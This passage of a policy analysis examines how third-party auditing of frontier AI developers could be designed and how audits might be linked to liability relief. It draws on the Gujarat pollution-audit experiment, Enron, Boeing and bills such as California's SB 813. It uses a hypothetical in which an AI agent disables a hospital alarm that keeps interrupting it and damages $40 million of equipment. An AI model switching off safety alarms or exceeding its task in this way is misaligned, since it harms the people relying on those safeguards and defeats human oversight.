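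Compulsory insurance could make lawsuits a deterrent again. If each IVO had to carry $500 million of cover, the expected payout would be $500,000 a year for the careful IVO and $5 million for the careless one. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the careless IVO far more, so careful work would pay for itself through lower premiums. The insurer would have to inspect each IVO's work to set the price, which would give the public a second check that doesn't depend on the Commerce Department.

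Congress could combine that insurance with a cap on an IVO's liability for negligence. The cap wouldn't apply to deliberate misconduct, even if the misconduct damaged only property. An auditor would know before entering the market the most it could lose from an honest mistake. The case for broader immunity would be stronger if insurers wouldn't sell the cover at a price auditors could afford, but section 5(q) would grant that immunity without first establishing whether affordable cover is available.

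## Evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

Companies outside the AI industry have chosen and paid their own auditors for decades, with mixed results. The best evidence on how well this works comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered that factories with a high potential to pollute submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

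The written safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit results unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

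The economists and the regulator tested a different system on all 473 plants that the audit rule covered in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a treatment with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Pooled fees.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to do the work and make a small profit.
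3. **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. This let the economists compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

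Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%.

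Better auditors don't seem to explain the change. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The gap between audits and re-checks gives less certain evidence about these firms' honesty, because fewer readings were re-checked.

The treated plants also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants strongly affect the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists capped the most extreme readings.

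Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because honest reports changed plants' behavior mainly where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit.

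Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a net benefit of $6,000 per treated plant. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to approve rule changes in 2012 and issue a revised scheme dated January 2015. The new rules require auditors to be assigned at random and their work to be re-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

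### Which part of the treatment worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the package's parts, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues' argument that each part depends on the others is therefore untested, though plausible. They reason that if plants could choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-checks. If officials assigned auditors but let the plant negotiate the fee, the fee might not cover the work. And if auditors got more money but nobody checked them, they could keep it without doing better audits.

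Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling, but when the new pay began it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although anything else that changed for those plants then could have had the same effect. There is a weaker hint that re-checks also helped, because audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

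The experiment also didn't test rotation, because the three-year limit already applied to everyone. But the limit wasn't enough by itself, since auditors under the old rules were filing false reports even though they also had to be certified and could lose their certificates.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, chose Arthur Andersen as its auditor and paid it about $52 million in 2000, including about $27 million for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts in which Enron used outside partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts, cutting its past profits by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later.

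Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001, several Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They decided to keep it, and one partner wrote in notes of the meeting that fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Accounting rules already banned audit fees that depended on the result, but wanting to keep Enron as a client still gave Andersen a strong reason to please it.

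Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The act also made independent directors, not executives, responsible for hiring the auditor. It stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge to hand over the audit after five years.

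Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt it. Companies also pay into a common fund under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but most of that money goes to inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, not to auditors.

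Some audits are still poor despite inspection. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and too little evidence doesn't mean the accounts were false. But without inspections, investors would know much less about how careful auditors are.

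### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

European law required a *notified body*, a private organization designated by a government, to approve a manufacturer's quality system before certain medical devices went on sale. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It didn't examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. French government inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in 2010. By then, an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women had received PIP implants.

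PIP's founder admitted that his staff had hidden the evidence from TÜV. The failure therefore differs from Enron's, where the auditor had seen much of the questionable accounting. TÜV may have done less because it wanted to keep PIP as a client, but its visits might have missed the fraud even if the government had paid for them.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine when patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in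 a case brought by other patients.

Later EU rules filled some of the gaps, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The notified body must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples of the devices or check the production process. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

### Boeing's own engineers

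The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorized a unit inside Boeing to do much of the 737 MAX's certification work on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid the unit's engineers, who numbered about 1,500. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the airplane's 87 certification plans to the unit.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

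House investigators found cases in which Boeing engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about problems and didn't report them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Pressure from Boeing wasn't the only cause, since two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and the FAA's own staff missed warning signs.

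In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer who acts on its behalf and to review critical design features before delegating them. Congress also banned managers from interfering with the engineers' work. But Boeing still employs these engineers, and an expert panel set up under the same law reported in 2024 that the company had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation.

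AI developers wouldn't employ their external auditors, so the auditors should face less pressure. The FAA's mistake is more relevant here. The agency had the legal power to check the work itself, but it delegated so much that it no longer understood an important part of the airplane. The Commerce Department could do the same if it relied on IVOs without keeping enough experts of its own.

### Laboratories that test products

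These three cases are well known because they went badly, so they don't show how often private checking fails. In electrical safety, it has worked tolerably for decades. The US government requires much of the electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved by a recognized private laboratory, which the manufacturer chooses and pays, as in the other cases.

The best-known of these laboratories is UL. Fire insurers funded it in the 1890s, and they wanted accurate results because they had to pay for the fires. Manufacturers later became its main source of income, but several features still help to keep laboratories careful:

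- **Published standards.** Another laboratory can usually repeat a test, and a careless one has a hard time explaining a very different result.
- **Visits to factories.** Inspectors return after approval, often without warning, to check that the factory still makes the product they tested.
- **Many clients.** A big laboratory can afford to lose one manufacturer, but not the trust of the shops and insurers that rely on its mark.
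- **Government oversight.** Officials inspect the laboratories and can withdraw their recognition.

No experiment has measured how many fires the laboratories prevent, and better wiring and building codes have also prevented some. The system also works less well for new products. When hoverboards became popular in 2015, manufacturers could get a charger or battery certified, but there was no safety standard for the complete device, and some caught fire. UL published a standard for the whole electrical system in early 2016, and that July companies recalled about 500,000 hoverboards. AI auditors are in a similar position to the laboratories in 2015, because they can test many parts of a model's safety but have no agreed standard for the whole.

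### Which remedies the AI rules contain

| Remedy | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fees that depend on the result | Yes | Not in the bill, though regulations could add it | Yes, for IVOs |
| Random assignment | No | No | No |
| Pooled fees | No | No | No |
| Re-checks | No | Only when officials order one | No set program so far |
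| Rotation of auditors | No | No | No set term so far |

Similarly, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* would forbid a developer from making a verifier's pay depend on the results, but the developer would still hire the verifier.

The power to order re-checks is the most promising remedy in the federal bill, but the department doesn't have to use it. Section 5(h) of the bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, also leaves the developer to "obtain" the extra assessment and doesn't require a different IVO, so the developer could hire the same one again or choose another that wants its business. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks never audited those plants, so they had no need to keep them as clients. The department should choose the second assessor itself and pay it from a fund that all very large developers contribute to.

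Re-checks would also have to work differently with so few auditors. A Gujarat audit team with 15 plants made 45 visits a year. If the colleges re-checked one visit in five at random, the team had almost no chance of avoiding a re-check all year. An IVO with one client might write only two reports a year. If the department repeated one report in five, the IVO would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of avoiding a re-check that year. Repeating part of every assessment would be better, for example by rerunning a few tests picked at random.

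Rotation and random assignment are more difficult. An IVO needs months to understand a developer's systems, so a new one every year would waste money and might miss more. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings, officials could assign auditors for longer than a year. If the department assigned an IVO for three years, and the developer could neither dismiss it early nor keep it afterwards, a harsh report would cost the IVO no future fees from that developer. But with only two or three qualified IVOs, the department would have little choice about who came next, and an IVO that also sold other services to the developer could still lose that business.

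### From pollution readings to AI

Random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks worked in Gujarat partly because pollution is easy to measure. The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings. Some AI audit work is similar, because a second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the model, or check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework.

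Other parts are judgments, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If two IVOs disagree, a re-check doesn't show which of them is wrong, or whether either was trying to please the client. Paying IVOs for agreeing with the re-check could make the assessments worse, because an auditor with an unusual but correct worry would lose money by reporting it. Any such bonus should apply only to results that another team can reproduce.

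Bias may matter more when the auditor has to use judgment, since a biased opinion is easier to defend than an invented number. Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because they are also judgments about what might go wrong. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This isn't proof, since companies that bring in more business may differ in other ways, but it suggests the problem isn't limited to pollution readings.

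There are also reasons to expect less bias in AI audits than in Gujarat, where auditors competed so hard on price that many charged less than an honest audit cost. Good AI auditors are scarce, so they can more easily turn down a client who wants a favorable report, and many of them chose this work because they worry about catastrophic risk. But the big credit rating agencies also had little competition, and their ratings were still unreliable. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore a poor forecast of the size of the effect in AI, although the direction is probably the same.

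Missing records could be a bigger problem for AI auditors than they were in Gujarat, where an inspector could usually take a new sample. A developer can change a model or delete its logs, and then nobody can repeat the original test. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticizes the FRONTIER Act on related grounds, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Requiring developers to save each model they release, along with its test results, would make re-checks much more useful.

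Even accurate reports may not change what developers do. In Gujarat, they barely changed the behavior of plants that faced only mild penalties. If Congress improved auditors' incentives but didn't clearly require developers to correct the problems found, the department might get more honest reports about weaknesses that developers still had little reason to fix.

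## Forms of liability relief for developers

A developer would have more reason to act on an auditor's findings if they affected what it had to pay in court. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to link audits to liability. The weakest lets a jury hear that an audit took place, and the strongest bars the lawsuit.

An invented case helps to compare these forms of relief. An energy company uses an AI agent to run the cooling system of a California hospital. The model behind the agent has passed an external audit. One night, the agent turns off an alarm that keeps interrupting it and then shuts down the wrong chillers. Nobody is hurt, but the heat ruins $40 million worth of scanners, drugs and laboratory equipment. The energy company has almost no money, so the hospital sues the model's developer for negligence. The hospital's best evidence is an internal test report showing that the developer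 knew the model sometimes disabled alarms.

The hospital has to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the damage. Suppose it has a 62.5% chance of proving carelessness and, if it does, an 80% chance of proving causation. Its chance of winning is 0.625 × 0.8 = 50%, so the claim is worth 50% × $40 million = $20 million on average. If both sides agreed on the odds and ignored legal costs, they would settle for about that amount.

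California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains. The developer can still argue that the energy company was at fault for letting the agent control the alarms.

### The audit as evidence

California's SB 813 illustrates three forms of relief, because Senator McNerney rewrote its liability clause several times.

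| Version | Effect in court | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate is an affirmative defense | Anyone sued over harm from the certified model |
| May 2025 | A certificate creates a rebuttable presumption of care | The developer |
| January 2026 | None listed | Nobody |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Either side |

The enacted version is the weakest. In the text GovBuddy reproduces, the clause applies to any lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by the development, modification or use of an AI system. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant if the audit followed a standard identified under the law.

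This changes little in the hospital's negligence case. California courts already let a defendant show that it followed recognized safety practices, and the jury can still decide that those practices weren't good enough. The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, opposed the 2025 bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), they argued that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with a certifier's standards, so the company didn't need a special defense. The final clause more or less turns their position into law.

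The clause could matter more in a product liability case, where plaintiffs often argue that the jury shouldn't hear how careful the maker was or what the rest of the industry does. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry custom may be admissible in such cases, depending on what it is meant to show. A developer could cite SB 813 to have its audit admitted as evidence, because the clause covers every kind of lawsuit over AI harm.

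The clause also helps the hospital. Because an audit isn't conclusive, a judge can't dismiss the case just because the developer had one. The clause also covers any audit that was performed, whether or not the developer passed, so the hospital could use it to tell the jury that the auditor had warned about disabled alarms. The hospital might still have to overcome other objections to the report, such as the rule against hearsay (using a statement made outside court to prove that it is true).

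A late change to the clause's wording favors developers. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the amendments McNerney accepted in July 2026, where the clause first appeared. That draft covered an audit performed "on the system or model", but the enacted text omits those words. A developer could try to rely on an audit of its internal controls, even if the auditor never tested the model that damaged the hospital. A good judge would let the hospital explain the difference, but some jurors may remember only that the company was audited.

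The law also bars liability based *solely* on failure to comply with one of its standards. The hospital couldn't win just by showing that the developer ignored a voluntary standard, though it might use that fact alongside others. It isn't clear yet which standards will count, because the state agency still has to publish its criteria.

By the time the clause appeared, the dispute was no longer about lawsuits. The Consumer Attorneys and the consumer and children's groups that had fought the 2025 version were not among the opponents listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The trade group TechNet still opposed the bill because it expected states to set conflicting standards. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission, which the final law dropped, could know enough to write standards for everything from health care to transport.

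### A presumption of care

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the bill's original defense with a rebuttable presumption. If the model held a valid certificate from a state-approved private body when the injury happened, the court would presume that the developer had taken due care.

The hospital already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption of care helps the developer only if overcoming it takes more proof than the hospital would have needed anyway. Under the amendment, the hospital could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". The internal test report would probably be enough. The presumption would then disappear, and the certificate would be one more piece of evidence. A strict judge might read "finds" as requiring stronger proof, but the amendment doesn't set a higher standard.

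A presumption of care protects a developer much more if the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence to overcome it. A jury that thought carelessness slightly more likely than not would then have to find for the developer. Even then, the presumption helps little against a claim that doesn't depend on care, such as a product liability claim over a manufacturing defect.

The May 2025 version protected only the developer. The energy company would have had to defend itself under ordinary law, even though it used a certified model.

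The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this version as a presumption of reasonable care and warned that it could add to the courts' costs. The committee then held the bill on May 23, according to the bill-tracking service Plural Policy. When the bill came back in January 2026, the Senate floor analysis listed no liability clause. Its section on costs still mentioned the presumption, probably because staff had copied it from the year before. TechNet now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives" for companies to take part, and the bill had in fact lost its main incentive.

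### An affirmative defense

An affirmative defense looks less generous than a presumption because the defendant has to prove it. How generous it is depends on what the defendant must prove.

To use the defense in the March 2025 version of SB 813, a developer only had to prove that the model was certified at the time of the injury, and a single document would be enough. The defense covered all claims for personal injury and property damage except those for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield" and advised companies to consider it when planning their insurance and their defense against lawsuits.

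Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee described the result as "near total immunity". They pointed out that it protected businesses using a model as well as its developer. In their example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't sue the company or the developer. The state could take away the certifier's status, but that wouldn't compensate anyone.

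Three consumer, children's and technology groups gave a more extreme example, in which a certified AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would keep its liability protection even if the attorney general had already begun to act against the certifier. The groups thought lawmakers should regulate AI like other dangerous products instead of rewarding developers for accepting regulation. Committee staff also worried about lenient certifiers, and noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

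The technology industry opposed the bill too, although the bill would have protected many technology companies from lawsuits. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill didn't define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm", and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to approve certifiers. TechNet preferred established international standards bodies. Supporters, including a group of academics and AI experts, agreed with Fathom that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than a traditional agency could. The committee approved the bill 10–0, but only after McNerney agreed to weaken the protection from lawsuits.

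Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a more demanding defense, which applies to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. The business must prove that it had a written cybersecurity program, that the program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework (such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology), and that it followed the program. The law doesn't require an audit or a certificate, so the business has to show the court what it did, and the plaintiff can challenge that evidence.

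Utah passed a similar law in 2021 with a useful exception. A business loses the defense if it knew about a threat and failed to take known precautions within a reasonable time, and the threat then led to the breach. The same exception in an AI law would help the hospital a lot, because the developer knew about the disabled alarms.

Neither state's law would apply to the hospital, which suffered no data breach. Copying these laws for AI would also be difficult. Companies have had decades to agree on basic security practices, such as limiting access and installing updates, but they have no comparable list for preventing an agent from mishandling a cooling system. Until they have one, a court would struggle to decide whether a developer's program met a meaningful standard.

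### Limits on damages

A legislature can also limit how much a successful plaintiff gets without changing the rules of proof. None of the main AI proposals relies on this, but some cybersecurity laws do. In Connecticut, a business that followed a recognized security framework doesn't have to pay punitive damages after a data breach, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

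These laws do not limit compensation for actual losses. Under such a law, the hospital could still recover its full $40 million, and the developer would avoid only the risk of punitive damages. Those are already hard to win in California, because the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

A cap on total damages is much harsher on victims. If a legislature set it at $10 million, the hospital could prove every part of its case and still be left with $30 million in uncompensated losses. A cap doesn't affect claims below it and removes more compensation as the harm grows, so it helps developers most in the disasters that frontier AI laws are supposed to prevent. It can be part of a fair bargain if paired with guaranteed insurance or a public compensation fund, but on its own it leaves victims to bear any losses above the cap.

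### Immunity

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the clearest proposal to give developers immunity in exchange for audits. Ball was then a researcher at the Mercatus Center and later became an AI adviser in the Trump White House. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

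The immunity wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could withdraw the private body's license. Ball mainly argues that without such a scheme, courts would write the safety rules for a general-purpose technology one lawsuit at a time, after the harm, and with little technical knowledge. Developers couldn't know the rules in advance.

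That is a fair criticism of lawsuits, but under his proposal courts would have to decide what counts as misuse, which would be difficult. If the energy company ignored an instruction never to give the agent control of alarms, the developer would call it misuse and claim immunity. The hospital would answer that the energy company had used the agent for an ordinary job and that the model had malfunctioned. With $40 million at stake, they could argue about this for years.

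Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the **RISE Act** in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their models. In return, developers would have to publish and promptly update technical documents on how they designed, trained and tested each model, and on its known failures and limits. They would not have to pass an audit. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

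The bill relies on the professional as a safeguard. A doctor is supposed to check an AI system's advice before following it, and her patient can still sue her for malpractice. This makes some sense for a tool that only gives advice, but much less for an agent that acts at night while the engineer responsible for the building is asleep. The hospital would argue that no professional was exercising judgment when the chillers stopped, so the immunity shouldn't apply.

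**Illinois SB 3444**, from 2026, would have protected developers against claims for the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Developers had to publish safety and transparency reports but did not have to pass an audit, and they were not protected if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

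OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it focused on reducing serious harm and would help avoid inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill because it wanted transparency laws to hold developers accountable, not free them from liability. SB 315, the law Illinois adopted that summer, requires an audit and gives developers no such immunity.

SB 3444 would not have shielded the developer from the hospital's $40 million claim, which is far below the bill's $1 billion threshold. A careless developer would have had to pay for this accident in full, but could have avoided paying for one 25 times larger. A company might struggle to insure itself against a $1 billion claim, which is a reason to limit its liability but not a good reason to leave the victims without any compensation.

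### The hospital's claim in dollars

The table below puts an illustrative value on each form of relief. The odds are invented, apart from the starting point of 50%.

| Form | Who must prove what | Chance of winning | Most the hospital can get | Settlement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief, no audit evidence | Hospital: carelessness and causation | 50% | $40 million | $20 million |
| Favorable audit as evidence | Same | 44% | $40 million | $17.6 million |
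| Weak presumption (SB 813, May 2025) | Hospital: some evidence of carelessness, then the same | 44% | $40 million | $17.6 million |
| Strong presumption | Hospital: carelessness by clear and convincing evidence, and causation | 28% | $40 million | $11.2 million |
| Ohio-style defense | Hospital: carelessness and causation. Developer: it followed a recognized safety program | 22% | $40 million | $8.8 million |
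| $10 million cap | Hospital: carelessness and causation | 44% | $10 million | $4.4 million |
| Immunity except for gross negligence | Hospital: gross negligence and causation | 10% | $40 million | $4 million |
| Certificate as a defense (SB 813, March 2025) | Developer: a valid certificate. Hospital: intentional misconduct | 1% | $40 million | $0.4 million |
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the case | 0% | $0 | $0 |

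A favorable audit is assumed to cut the hospital's chance of proving carelessness from 62.5% to 55%. Multiplying this by the 80% chance of proving causation gives a 44% chance of winning. An audit that had warned about the alarms might instead raise the chance of proving carelessness to 75%, making the claim worth $24 million. The strong presumption cuts the chance of proving carelessness to 35%. The Ohio-style defense is assumed to succeed in half the cases the hospital would otherwise win.

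The legal labels are a poor guide to the value of the relief. The hospital would get a tenth as much under SB 813's original affirmative defense as under an immunity that does not cover gross negligence. A better starting point for comparing bills is what the developer has to show and which kinds of misconduct the protection excludes.

An immunity can also end the case before a court orders the developer to hand over its records, so the hospital might never see the internal test report. Under a presumption or an Ohio-style defense, the hospital would usually get the records first. The odds for immunity may therefore overstate the hospital's chances, because they are based on it already having its best evidence.

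Weak relief might not persuade developers to volunteer for an audit. Suppose a developer expects one claim like the hospital's every 20 years. A favorable audit saves it $2.4 million on that claim, or $120,000 a year. Brundage's team estimates that even a basic audit costs at least $300,000. The original SB 813 defense would save $19.6 million per claim, or $980,000 a year, which would easily pay for a basic audit. A developer might still want an audit to reassure its customers, but the enacted version of SB 813 gives it little legal reason to pay for one.

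### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace

Preemption doesn't fit on this scale, because it can remove a state regulation without affecting lawsuits. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, seems to do mostly that. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Transparency:** disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, what its tests found, and what its models can do where that bears on those risks.
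- **Outside audits:** assessment or certification of a developer's work on catastrophic risks, including any rule that makes approval a condition of releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to a state about safety or security incidents and other events that bear on catastrophic harm.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this as matching preemption to the functions the federal law would take over. Section 9 of the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published would still let states enforce generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for state governments' own use of AI.

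Section 9 doesn't mention tort suits, but the hospital's claim should survive. Negligence law is generally applicable because it applies to everyone, not just AI developers. The hospital also seeks compensation for the damage, not disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

Section 9 would be more likely to block other claims. Suppose a model caused $2 billion in damage, and the victims argued that the developer should have warned them about a danger it had found in testing. The developer could answer that this would impose a duty to disclose catastrophic risks, which section 9 reserves for federal law. It could make the same argument if the victims said that a careful company would have hired an outside auditor. Section 9 uses the word "requirement", which the Supreme Court has read in some federal laws, including the one on medical devices, to cover duties that courts enforce through lawsuits.

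The victims would probably win this argument, because the bill also protects generally applicable "requirements." But they shouldn't have to face that uncertainty after a disaster, and Congress could remove it by adding one sentence stating that the act doesn't affect claims for damages under state tort law.

A state law that made AI developers strictly liable for harm would target developers, so the exception for general laws wouldn't cover it. It might survive anyway, because it would require compensation rather than transparency, audits or reporting. SB 813's evidence clause should survive for a similar reason, since it governs how courts treat an audit and doesn't require developers to do anything.

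The bill has two other drafting problems:

- **"New" obligations.** If "new" means adopted after the federal act, the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive, although Trahan's office says the section targets them. It probably means obligations beyond those that existed without the state law, but the bill doesn't define the word.
- **Small developers.** Section 9 protects everyone who builds or trains an AI model, not just frontier developers. The part on incidents isn't clearly limited to catastrophic risks. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring incident reports about smaller models, and the federal act wouldn't require them either.

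The broader draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would instead have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, with a three-year limit, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have preserved general laws and state authority over what happens once a model is in use. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace California's law on publishing summaries of training data and parts of its law on watermarks for AI content.

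At a panel in December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption clause in the frontier bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Section 9 as introduced has no time limit, so it is worse for states on this point than Fiefia suggested.

Trahan's outline of November 19 would reduce the problem by letting stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and raises the question of whether it would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. It largely would, so the change would make the bill somewhat less appealing to companies, and perhaps to Republicans. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count, so most bills will still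 need some Republican votes to get past a filibuster.

### Proposals that make developers easier to sue

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which would expose AI developers to lawsuits rather than protect them. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would let people sue developers for negligence, for breach of warranty, and under *strict liability*, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. They could claim for property damage, physical injury, financial loss, reputational damage and psychological anguish.

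The draft would also make these claims easier to prove, since a plaintiff wouldn't have to show that a better design existed if the developer's was "manifestly unreasonable". A business that substantially modified a system, or intentionally misused it, would face the same liability as the developer. Contracts couldn't waive a victim's rights or unreasonably limit what a company had to pay.

Strict liability would help the hospital most. The hospital could argue that an agent that turns off alarms is defective, however carefully the developer tested it. If this raised its chance of winning the first point to 75%, its overall chance would be 60% and the claim would be worth $24 million. If the developer and the energy company both contributed to the harm, joint and several liability would let the hospital collect the whole sum from the developer. California already has that rule for economic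 losses, but not every state does.

Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections, so it isn't simply a trade of federal liability for state regulation. Two years after enactment, it would also repeal Section 230, which shields websites from many claims over what their users post. The repeal would affect many companies outside AI, which makes the package harder to pass.

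**The EU's new Product Liability Directive**, unlike the American drafts, has been adopted. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

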